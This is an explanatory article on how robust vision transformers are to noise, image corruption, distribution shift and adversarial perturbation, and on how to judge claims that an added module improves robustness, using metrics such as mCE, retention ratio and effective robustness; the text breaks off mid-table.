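# Robustness of vision transformers to noise, distribution shift and adversarial attack, and how to test claims that an added module provides it

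## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what robustness can mean

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and processes the tokens with layers of self-attention, an operation that replaces each token with a weighted average computed over all of them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. It changes as little as possible from the transformer that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Before ViTs, convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over the image, dominated computer vision.

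Besides classifying images, ViTs now estimate depth, retrieve similar pictures and supply the visual input of language models. PaliGemma, one of the systems attacked in *Dithering Defense* (2026), joins the image encoder SigLIP to a language model. It keeps the encoder's weights frozen, so a weakness in the encoder carries over into the larger system.

Vision transformers become less accurate when images are noisy, when they come from a different source than the training data, and most of all when someone alters them on purpose. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) lists robustness among the conditions for trusting a transformer, along with interpretability, fairness and privacy. Researchers keep proposing new attention layers, filters and blocks in response, and they usually report that the addition makes the model robust. But "robust" can refer to several different measurements,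 and a module can improve one without improving another.

### From pixels to a label

A vision transformer that uses 16-by-16-pixel patches divides a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model flattens each patch and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a token. In ViT-Base, the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues list, with 86 million parameters, each token also has 768 entries.

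The tokens don't yet encode where their patches were in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to each one. These vectors initially carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, but after training, neighboring patches have similar vectors. The model also adds a learned vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

ViT-Base then applies twelve layers, each with two stages. Self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately, widening it from 768 to 3,072 entries, applying a nonlinear function and narrowing it back to 768. Each stage normalizes its input before processing it and adds its output to the unnormalized input, so a token keeps part of its earlier content. After the last layer, a linear classifier converts the class token into one score per class (1,000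 classes for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs), and the class with the highest score becomes the predicted label.

The class token starts out identical for every image. It gets all its information about the image through attention, the only stage at which tokens mix. This is one reason so many proposals for a more robust ViT modify attention.

### One attention step by hand

Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the operation is

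softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V

where D is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax exponentiates the entries of each row and divides them by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, called heads, side by side in every layer, each with D = 64. The division by √D keeps the dot products in a workable range. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, Vaswani and colleagues point out, their dot product has variance D, and they suspected that large products push the softmax into regions where its gradients nearly vanish.

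For a small example, take three tokens with two entries each, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), and let every query, key and value simply equal its token. The dot products of A with A, B and C are 1, 0 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 0 and 0.71, and exponentiating gives 2.03, 1 and 2.03, with a sum of 5.06. The weights are therefore 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, and the output for A is

0.40 × (1, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 1) + 0.40 × (1, 1) = (0.80, 0.60).

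Now change C to (2, 0) and leave A and B alone.

| Token | Output when C = (1, 1) | Output when C = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.60) | (1.44, 0.14) |
| B | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.74, 0.50) |
| C | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.72, 0.05) |

All three outputs change, although only C's input changed. C's new value changes what is being averaged, and its new key changes the weights. A's weight on C rises from 0.40 to 0.58, while B's falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Because a softmax weight is never exactly zero, attention cannot exclude a token entirely. In a full ViT, each token also keeps its earlier content, which dilutes the effect, but the altered patch can influence the others again in every layer. This arithmetic does not show whether the label would change.

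In a CNN, each output of a convolutional layer depends on a small neighborhood, often 3 by 3 positions, so an altered pixel affects only nearby outputs at first, and its influence widens layer by layer. The layer also applies the same filter everywhere, so a shifted object produces a shifted response. A ViT, by contrast, has to learn spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stay local. They also found that ViTs trail comparable CNNs by a few points of accuracy when ImageNet is the only training data, but overtake them after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images. Global mixing could plausibly make a ViT less robust, because one bad patch can affect all the others, or more robust, because attention can learn to give a bad patch little weight. This uncertainty is a good reason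 to measure robustness directly.

### Three quantities that go by one name

Accuracy under corruption is an average. A corruption is a change made without regard to the model, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to corruption as

E over c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

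the probability that the classifier f gives the correct label y to an image x after corruption c, averaged over the corruptions one expects to meet. Modern ViTs do respectably here. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the best of four models sharing the ViT-L/14 architecture failed on fewer than 30 percent of images even at the harshest of five severity levels.

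Accuracy under distribution shift is a model's accuracy on images from a different source than its training data, such as sketches or paintings for a model trained on photographs. These images have not been degraded and may be perfectly sharp. Careful studies report this accuracy separately from accuracy on corrupted images. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), for example, does so for five out-of-distribution test sets.

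Worst-case accuracy is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which is a description of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or a particular one), capabilities (what may change, and by how much) and knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe outputs. The paper recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about how a defense works, because withstanding a white-box attacker implies withstanding a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

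The usual capability is a limit on the change to any single pixel value, the perturbation budget ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, fix it at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of images only 32 pixels wide. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ImageNet attacker may move each one by at most four steps. Robust accuracy on n test images is then

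RA(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ],

where δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. An image counts only if the model labels it correctly under every permitted perturbation. Setting ε to zero gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model gets right, which is therefore a ceiling on robust accuracy. The minimum sits inside the sum because the attacker may tailor δ to each image. Placed outside, it would describe a much weaker opponent who has to use one perturbation for the whole test set.

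Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so *RobustBlack* (2024) cautions that it reflects a model's initial performance as well as its resistance to attack. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the percentage of initially correctly labeled images that the model mislabels under attack. If a model has 80 percent clean accuracy and 40 percent robust accuracy, the attack success rate is 50 percent.

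Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a model of realistic size. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and just moving each one up or down by the full budget gives 2^150,528 candidates. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search for a harmful δ, and count how often it fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that the resulting figure is an upper bound, because a better search might succeed where this one failed.

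Accuracy under a single attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) used several attacks to test a ViT-B that had learned its features without labels, through a method called DINO. The model's accuracy was 77.99 percent on clean images, 76.67 percent under an attack that alters a single pixel, 57.88 and 8.58 percent under two settings of one gradient attack, and 0 percent under the CW attack. The attacks had different limits on how they could change an image, which explains part of the spread. Even so, the statement "the model is 77 percent accurate under attack" would be true of the one-pixel test but badly misleading about the model's robustness in general.

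### Why good averages do not bound the worst case

Average accuracy can be close to perfect while the minimum is zero. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately. Corruption benchmarks and collections of sketches are fixed samples, assembled without reference to the model under test, and they leave almost all of the small box around each image untested.

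Random noise must be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's output, and the gap is especially large for images because they have so many dimensions. Near a given picture, the decision boundary is often almost flat, and an attacker can move straight toward it. A random perturbation in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction, so it must be about √d times longer to reach the boundary. For ImageNet-sized inputs, the factor is roughly 400. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this relation for flat boundaries and extends it to gently curved ones. It also considers an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace containing 1 percent of the dimensions. The necessary length is then only about ten times the minimum, so even this limited choice recovers most of the attacker's advantage.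 The paper's experiments used CNNs, but the argument concerns the shape of the boundary and would apply to any classifier with a similarly flat one.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example for a flat decision boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear model misclassifies 1 percent of the copies made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, a typical copy is at distance 5.54 from the original image. The nearest error is at distance 0.23, more than twenty times closer.

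Ford and colleagues regard errors in noise and adversarial perturbations as one phenomenon, and they found that training against either tends to help with both. Even so, a good noise score is weak evidence of adversarial robustness. When RobustBench limits the overall length of a perturbation on CIFAR-10, it allows a length of 0.5. By Ford and colleagues' formula, a linear model whose nearest error is farther away than that must have an error rate below about 3 in 10 million in that same noise. A test on a few thousand noisy images cannot distinguish such a model from one that errs a hundred times as often. The relation is also less exact in practice. Among the networks they examined, the one with adversarial training (training on perturbations generated against the model itself) departed furthest from the linear prediction, with errors lying farther away than its noise performance implied.

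Real models can have one kind of robustness without another. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defense that attackers had already bypassed, and found that it gave substantial gains on common perturbations. CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images, is known for staying accurate across image sources, but the undefended ViT-B/16 version keeps 0.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet under the attack in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (2026). Resistance to attack also does not guarantee accuracy on other kinds of images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a CLIP model hardened against attack scored 34.17 percent, lower than plain CLIP, on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers.

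### What a claim of robustness asserts

The claim that an added module makes a ViT robust has three parts, any of which can be false while the others are true: accuracy is higher under a specified alteration, the measurement is sound, and the module caused the improvement.

A claim of robustness can be tested once it names the alteration. "Robust" alone could refer to fog, sketches or a white-box attacker with a budget of 4/255. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a proposed defense is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Results should also be reported separately for each condition. For example, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives separate figures for its larger model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255.

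The soundness of a robustness result depends mostly on the attack. Croce and colleagues warn that a poor choice of method, step size or number of iterations can make a model appear more robust than it is, and some designs disrupt the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the harmful perturbations. Sample size also matters, because strong attacks are slow and researchers run them on subsets. The study just mentioned used 1,000 images per dataset to measure robust accuracy, while *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust models, used 5,000. Near 50 percent accuracy, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 3 points either way with 1,000 images and about 1.4 points with 5,000.

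A table of results rarely shows whether a new module caused the improvement. Papers usually introduce a module together with a training schedule, data augmentation and sometimes extra data, all of which affect accuracy by themselves. In the original ViT experiments, self-supervised pre-training raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 2 points over training from scratch, to 79.9 percent, and supervised pre-training added about a further 4 points, all with the same architecture. If a model with a new module beats another paper's ViT by 3 points, differences of this kind could explain the whole margin. Crediting the module requires a matched baseline, a second model with the same data, training and evaluation that lacks only the module.

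## Measuring accuracy under noise and image corruption

The usual test of a classifier on degraded photographs is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the image (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each is applied at five severities, giving 75 altered copies of the validation set. The model should not have been trained on any of the 15 corruptions. The researcher records its error rate E on each copy.

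Fog usually hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, so error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early CNN. For a corruption c, summing over severities s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a CNN that serves as the standard comparison in this field, scores 76.7.

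mCE values from different papers may not be comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have generated the corrupted images in slightly different ways. It states which set of AlexNet errors it uses to normalize its mCE, and reports the unnormalized average error alongside it. File format can also matter, because the official images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image has slight compression artifacts too.

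### Gains that come from clean accuracy

A model can improve on corrupted images simply because it classifies all images better. The retention ratio, which is accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy, helps separate this general improvement from a gain in robustness. Suppose a baseline and two modified versions score as follows.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Points lost | Retention ratio |
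|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 45% | 30 | 0.60 |
| With module X | 80% | 48% | 32 | 0.60 |
| With module Y | 75% | 48% | 27 | 0.64 |

Modules X and Y each improve accuracy on corrupted images by three points over the baseline. Module X has higher clean accuracy than the baseline but keeps the same share of it under corruption, so its whole gain comes from the higher clean accuracy. Module Y has the same clean accuracy as the baseline and loses less of it under corruption.

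Hendrycks and Dietterich use a related measure, the relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from every corrupted error before dividing by AlexNet's figures. It counts the points of accuracy lost, so module X would score slightly worse than the baseline, although their retention ratios are equal. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results include a real case of module X. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent and the mCE from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose to 105.0. DenseNet-121, another CNN, resembles module Y. Its clean error is higher than ResNet-50's, at 25.6 percent, but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) are lower.

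The retention ratio, which is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, is misleading on its own. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a perfect ratio of 1, so papers should report both accuracies with the ratio.

### Missing and corrupted patches

Vision transformers can stay accurate when part of the image is missing. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen patches in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT, a family of ViTs trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation (random alteration of the training images). With half of the patches black, DeiT-S, which is about the size of ResNet-50, was 70 percent accurate, while ResNet-50 was 0.1 percent accurate, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B fell from 81.7 percent on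 whole images to 75.5 percent with half of the patches black, a retention ratio of 0.92, and to 37 percent with 90 percent of them black.

The black squares lined up with the ViTs' patches, which might have favored the ViTs, so Naseer and colleagues shifted the grid and changed the size of the squares. The ViTs generally remained more accurate than the CNN, although ViT-L lost much of its accuracy on the shifted grid, and the gap shrank when the squares were very large. Some of the ViTs' accuracy may also come from the background, since *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that ViTs are better than CNNs at inferring the correct class from it.

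Differences in training are another possible explanation. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) removed them in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* by training ResNets with exactly the recipe used for DeiT. ResNet-50 and DeiT-small had similar clean accuracy (78.8 and 79.9 percent). They took 10,000 images that both models labeled correctly and applied the ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, to some of each image's 196 patches. The table gives the percentage of these images that each model then mislabeled.

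| Corrupted patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 (all) | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

ResNet-50 fails 2.5 times as often as DeiT-small when about half of the patches are corrupted, but only 1.3 times as often when all of them are. Corrupting the last 36 clean patches raises DeiT-small's failure rate from 22.1 to 38.9 percent, while ResNet-50's rises far less. Much of the ViT's advantage thus seems to depend on having some clean patches to draw on, which ordinary ImageNet-C images lack because they are corrupted all over.

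Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues provides similar evidence. When they blacked out half of the individual pixels instead of half of the patches, the models were generally less accurate. Removing 98 of 196 patches leaves 98 tokens intact. If each pixel has an even chance of removal, a 16-by-16 patch stays intact with probability 2^−256, so in practice every token is affected. However, blacking out pixels is different from adding noise to them, and neither this experiment nor the one by Gu and colleagues keeps the total amount of noise fixed while changing only how widely it is spread.

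Larger ViTs do better on corrupted images. Naseer and colleagues measured an mCE of 71.1 for DeiT-T, 54.6 for DeiT-S and 48.5 for DeiT-B. Clean accuracy also rises with size, so the mCE alone cannot show whether larger models have a higher retention ratio. They appear to in the results of Gu and colleagues, who counted only images that the model classified correctly before corruption. With every patch corrupted, DeiT-tiny fails on 55.9 percent of these images and DeiT-small on 38.9 percent. The comparison is approximate because the two models' sets of images differ somewhat.

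### Do ViTs rely on coarse structure?

One proposed explanation for these results is based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies vary slowly across the image and carry its layout and large shapes, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Blur removes high frequencies. Gaussian noise adds equal power at all frequencies, but photographs have little power at high frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first. A model that relied mainly on low frequencies should therefore tolerate both blur and noise.

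Tests on filtered images suggest that ViTs rely more on low frequencies than CNNs do. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), ViT-B was more accurate than a ResNet on images containing only low frequencies, while CNNs made better use of high frequencies. Using attacks limited to one frequency band, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViTs withstand high-frequency perturbations better than CNNs do. It also found that adding convolutional blocks to a ViT can reduce this advantage.

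The same reliance makes ViTs vulnerable to changes in the low frequencies. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built an attack that alters either an image's pixel values or its Fourier transform, which gives the strength (magnitude) and position (phase) of each wave in the image. At equal image quality, changing pixels worked best against ResNets, and changing phases worked best against most of the transformers. When they confined the phase changes to the highest frequencies, the attack became stronger against ResNet-50 but was at its weakest against ViT-B. These perturbations are worst-case, so they show which frequencies a model depends on but don't predict its accuracy in fog or noise.

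Training also affects this preference. The DeiT-S in that study was trained partly to imitate a CNN and, like the ResNets, was most vulnerable to pixel changes. A DeiT-S trained without the imitation was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers.

Training a model to favor shape over texture does not reliably make it more robust to corruption. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on stylized images, which keep the shapes of objects but replace their texture. The model's preference for shape rose sharply, but its mCE worsened from 54.6 to 84.0. Part of that increase reflects lower accuracy in general, since the model was only 52.5 percent accurate on clean ImageNet images. It was also trained without the usual augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich evaluated a ResNet-50 trained on both stylized and ordinary images, and its mCE was 69.3, compared with 76.7 for the standard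 ResNet-50. Shape preference could still contribute to robustness, but these results do not isolate its effect.

### Does attention average the noise away?

A second explanation starts from the fact that self-attention computes weighted averages. If each value vector carries independent noise of variance σ², and the weights w₁, w₂, … are fixed, the noise in the output has variance

σ² Σⱼ wⱼ².

Equal weights on 197 tokens would divide the standard deviation of the noise by √197, or about 14. The weights 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 from the example in the previous section would reduce it only to 60 percent of its original value, and a single weight close to 1 would leave it almost unchanged.

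Trained models violate both assumptions behind the large reduction, that attention weights are equal and that they are fixed. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) found that in FAN, a ViT variant, most output tokens attend mainly to the same few tokens, so the weights are far from equal. The weights are not fixed either, because noise also enters the queries and keys. In the same paper, adding Gaussian noise to an image entirely changed which tokens were important.

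A more careful version of the averaging argument treats attention as a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies relative to low ones. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that an attention block is such a filter, and that multiple heads, skip connections and feed-forward layers can slow the loss of high frequencies but cannot restore them selectively. Frequency here means variation from one token to the next. Detail finer than a patch is encoded within a single token, so averaging across tokens does not directly filter it, and the theorem does not by itself explain tolerance to pixel noise. The filtering also weakens useful detail as much as noise.

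The patch experiments fit a different explanation, that attention gives less weight to damaged patches. In Gu and colleagues' attention maps, corrupted patches received little weight even when they covered the main object. An adversarial patch, however, can be designed to attract attention. A single one fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 percent of images, compared with 30.6 percent for ResNet-50, and making the attention weights more even reduced that vulnerability. So a module that changes how evenly attention is spread could plausibly make a model more robust to one kind of damage and less robust to another.

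### What changes when a ViT trains on corrupted images

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of a ViT before and after fine-tuning on corrupted images. Despite the title, the images had ordinary corruptions rather than adversarial perturbations. The researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16 separately on six sets of 10,000 images, each with Gaussian blur (which they call a low-frequency corruption) or Gaussian noise (high-frequency) at severity 1, 2 or 4.

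The original model correctly classified 64.9 percent of 1,000 new blurred images. Three models fine-tuned on increasing levels of blur scored 72.5, 74.4 and 75.3 percent. Their improvement over the original is well beyond sampling error, but the differences among them may not be. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the retention ratio on blurred images rose too. However, tuning on blur did not improve accuracy on noise, or vice versa. If fine-tuning had taught the model to rely more on coarse structure in general, one would expect some improvement on both.

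Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the class token after each layer to see where in the network the change occurred. In the tuned models, the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer, more noticeably for blur than for noise. They also measured the entropy of the attention weights, −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ, which is high when a token spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few others. Entropy differed between clean and corrupted images, and fine-tuning on blur altered the difference. The direction of the difference is unclear because they interpret both negative and positive values as more concentrated attention on the corrupted image.

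Finally, they trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last transformer layer. These networks re-express the layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers compared each clean image's features with those of its blurred copy. The similarities had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning, so the tuned model had apparently not learned to represent blurred images much more like sharp ones. Its extra 10 points of accuracy must come from changes that this comparison doesn't detect, perhaps small shifts that move an image across the boundary between two classes.

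### When the test corruptions are no longer new

As the failure to transfer between blur and noise shows, a model trained on distortions similar to ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions can score well without being more robust to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and supply four others for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), but they permit other distortions and standard augmentation during training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found that some augmentations proposed for robustness work well only because they resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. Augmentation can also have a large effect, as when Naseer and colleagues measured an mCE of 65.3 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and 76.7 for the same architecture trained without it.

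Training on images collected from the web creates the same problem unintentionally. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a web collection used to train many recent models, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. They also measured how far apart sets of images lie in a network's feature space, using the Fréchet inception distance. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark.

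The LAION-C benchmark uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in online images. Mosaic rebuilds the image from small unrelated photographs, Glitched shifts strips and color channels, and Vertical Lines redraws the image in short line segments. Geometric Shapes and Stickers cover the image with shapes or image fragments, and Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares. Each distortion has five severity levels. Models and people choose among 16 broad classes, so random guessing gives 6.25 percent accuracy.

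The table below shows average accuracy. The last column leaves out Geometric Shapes and Stickers because the paper gives conflicting figures for them. For one ViT-H model, the main results list 64.4 percent on Geometric Shapes, but the breakdown by severity averages about 12 percent.

| Model or observer | All six distortions | Without the two inconsistent ones |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (ViT) | 67.5 | 67.6 |
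| EVA02-L (ViT) | 66.8 | 70.9 |
| ViT-L, CLIP pre-training | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| ViT-H, LAION pre-training | 57.3 | 63.6 |
| Best person on each distortion | 55.2 | 63.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (CNN), LAION pre-training | 54.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k pre-training | 47.1 | 55.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 54.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 22.8 |

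The GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores do not describe current systems, because both models date from 2024 and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Among the dedicated classifiers, a large CNN pre-trained on LAION matches the ViT-H pre-trained on the same source. The very large gap between the ViTs and ResNet-50 is therefore hard to attribute to attention, since ResNet-50 is also smaller and was trained on far less data.

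The best models beat the best human participants on average, but EVA02-L's lead on the four consistent distortions comes from the checkerboard, where it scored 93.6 percent and the best person scored 63.4 percent. The best people still scored slightly higher on Mosaic and Glitched. High accuracy under heavy occlusion may not mean that a model recognizes the object. At the highest severity, stickers cover about 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then identify the class from the background.

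The effect of patch size is difficult to assess from these results. A ViT-B with 32-pixel patches scored 36.4 percent and one with 16-pixel patches scored 47.1 percent, but the two models also differ in pre-training data and image resolution. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-T with different patch sizes, but tested those versions on shuffled images instead of corrupted ones.

Across 40 models, Li and colleagues report a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Ignoring ties, about one pair of models in six changes order between the two benchmarks. Training on similar distortions can also raise LAION-C scores, the problem the benchmark was meant to solve. When they fine-tuned the ViT-H on LAION-C's distortions, its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51.2 to 93.6 percent. A LAION-C score therefore indicates robustness to unfamiliar corruption only if the model has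 not trained on similar images.

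## Measuring accuracy on images from a different source

A classifier can also lose accuracy on undamaged images if they come from a different source than its training data. Corruption benchmarks are a poor guide to this loss. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models. Among those with special training, a modified design or extra data, robustness on a new set of photographs, after allowing for clean accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruption and −0.05 with resistance to gradient attacks.

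### What each test set changes

The five test sets in common use all use ImageNet's class labels, so a model trained on ImageNet can be tested on them without further training.

| Test set | Classes shared with ImageNet | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | A new sample of 10,000 photographs, collected by the original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 renditions, including paintings, embroidery, cartoons and toys |
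| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Black-and-white drawings, 50 per class |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ObjectNet | 113 | Crowdsourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |

When a test set covers only some of the classes, accuracy on it should be compared with clean accuracy on those same classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90 percent on normal photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. ResNet-50 scores about 76 percent on all 1,000 classes, so using that figure as the baseline would understate the drop.

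*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a test set meant to involve almost no shift. Its photographs came from the same website and period as the originals, and annotators received the same instructions. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, although they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test set had inflated its scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder.

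Part of that difficulty is a statistical artifact. Recht and colleagues matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of annotators who accept an image's label, but they had to estimate it from a limited number of annotators. Some images got a high estimate by luck, so matching on the estimates let images into the new set that were harder than they appeared. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces the bias to this measurement error, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite its estimate that the true drop in accuracy is below 3.6 points. ImageNet-V2 is still useful for comparing models because they are all tested on the same images.

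### Why ImageNet-A can favor a ViT

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labeled photographs and showed ten crops of each to two ResNet-50 networks. They discarded an image if the networks got any crop right, or if either one gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. They then limited repeated confusions between the same two classes, which reduced the set to 1,452, and picked 80 of those by hand. They estimate that people score about 90 percent on the finished dataset, while a newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17 percent.

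This selection lowers the score of any model whose mistakes resemble ResNet-50's. Suppose two classifiers each get 80 of 100 photographs right, and a researcher keeps only the 20 that the first one got wrong. The first now scores zero. The second scores about 80 percent if its errors are unrelated to the first one's, and zero if they are identical. Since the two were equally accurate on the original 100, the gap between these scores reflects only how much their errors overlap.

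A ViT differs from ResNet-50 more than another CNN does, so it may share fewer of ResNet-50's errors. Scores on ImageNet-A are consistent with this. DenseNet-121, a CNN, scores 2.16 percent, and DeiT-tiny, a ViT, scores 7.25 percent even though its clean accuracy, about 72 percent, is lower than ResNet-50's. But DeiT's training includes Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that Mixup alone raises ResNet-50 to 6.6 percent, which covers most of the difference between DenseNet-121 and DeiT-tiny.

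Object size may also affect the comparison. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), a redesigned ResNet beat DeiT-S on ImageNet-R (46.0 against 41.9 percent) and ImageNet-Sketch (32.6 against 29.1 percent), but the redesigned networks scored lower than DeiT-S on ImageNet-A. Larger input images narrowed that gap considerably, and the paper conjectures that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller. A ViT's lead on ImageNet-A alone is therefore weak evidence that attention handles unfamiliar images better.

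### Effective robustness

As with corruption, higher clean accuracy can account for a gain under shift. Taori and colleagues allow for this by fitting a curve β through the results of 78 models trained on ImageNet without any robustness measure. The curve predicts accuracy on the shifted set from clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

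ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_clean(f)).

Taori and colleagues rescale the accuracies before fitting, but for ImageNet-V2 a straight line from Recht and colleagues is close enough for an example. With accuracies in percent, the line is β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2. ResNet-152 has 78.3 percent clean accuracy, so its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is 66.7 percent. Its measured accuracy is 67.0 percent, which gives an effective robustness of 0.3 points. The models in the next table are invented.

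| Model | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted | Effective robustness | Change from baseline on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.0 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0.0 | – |
| With module P | 79.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
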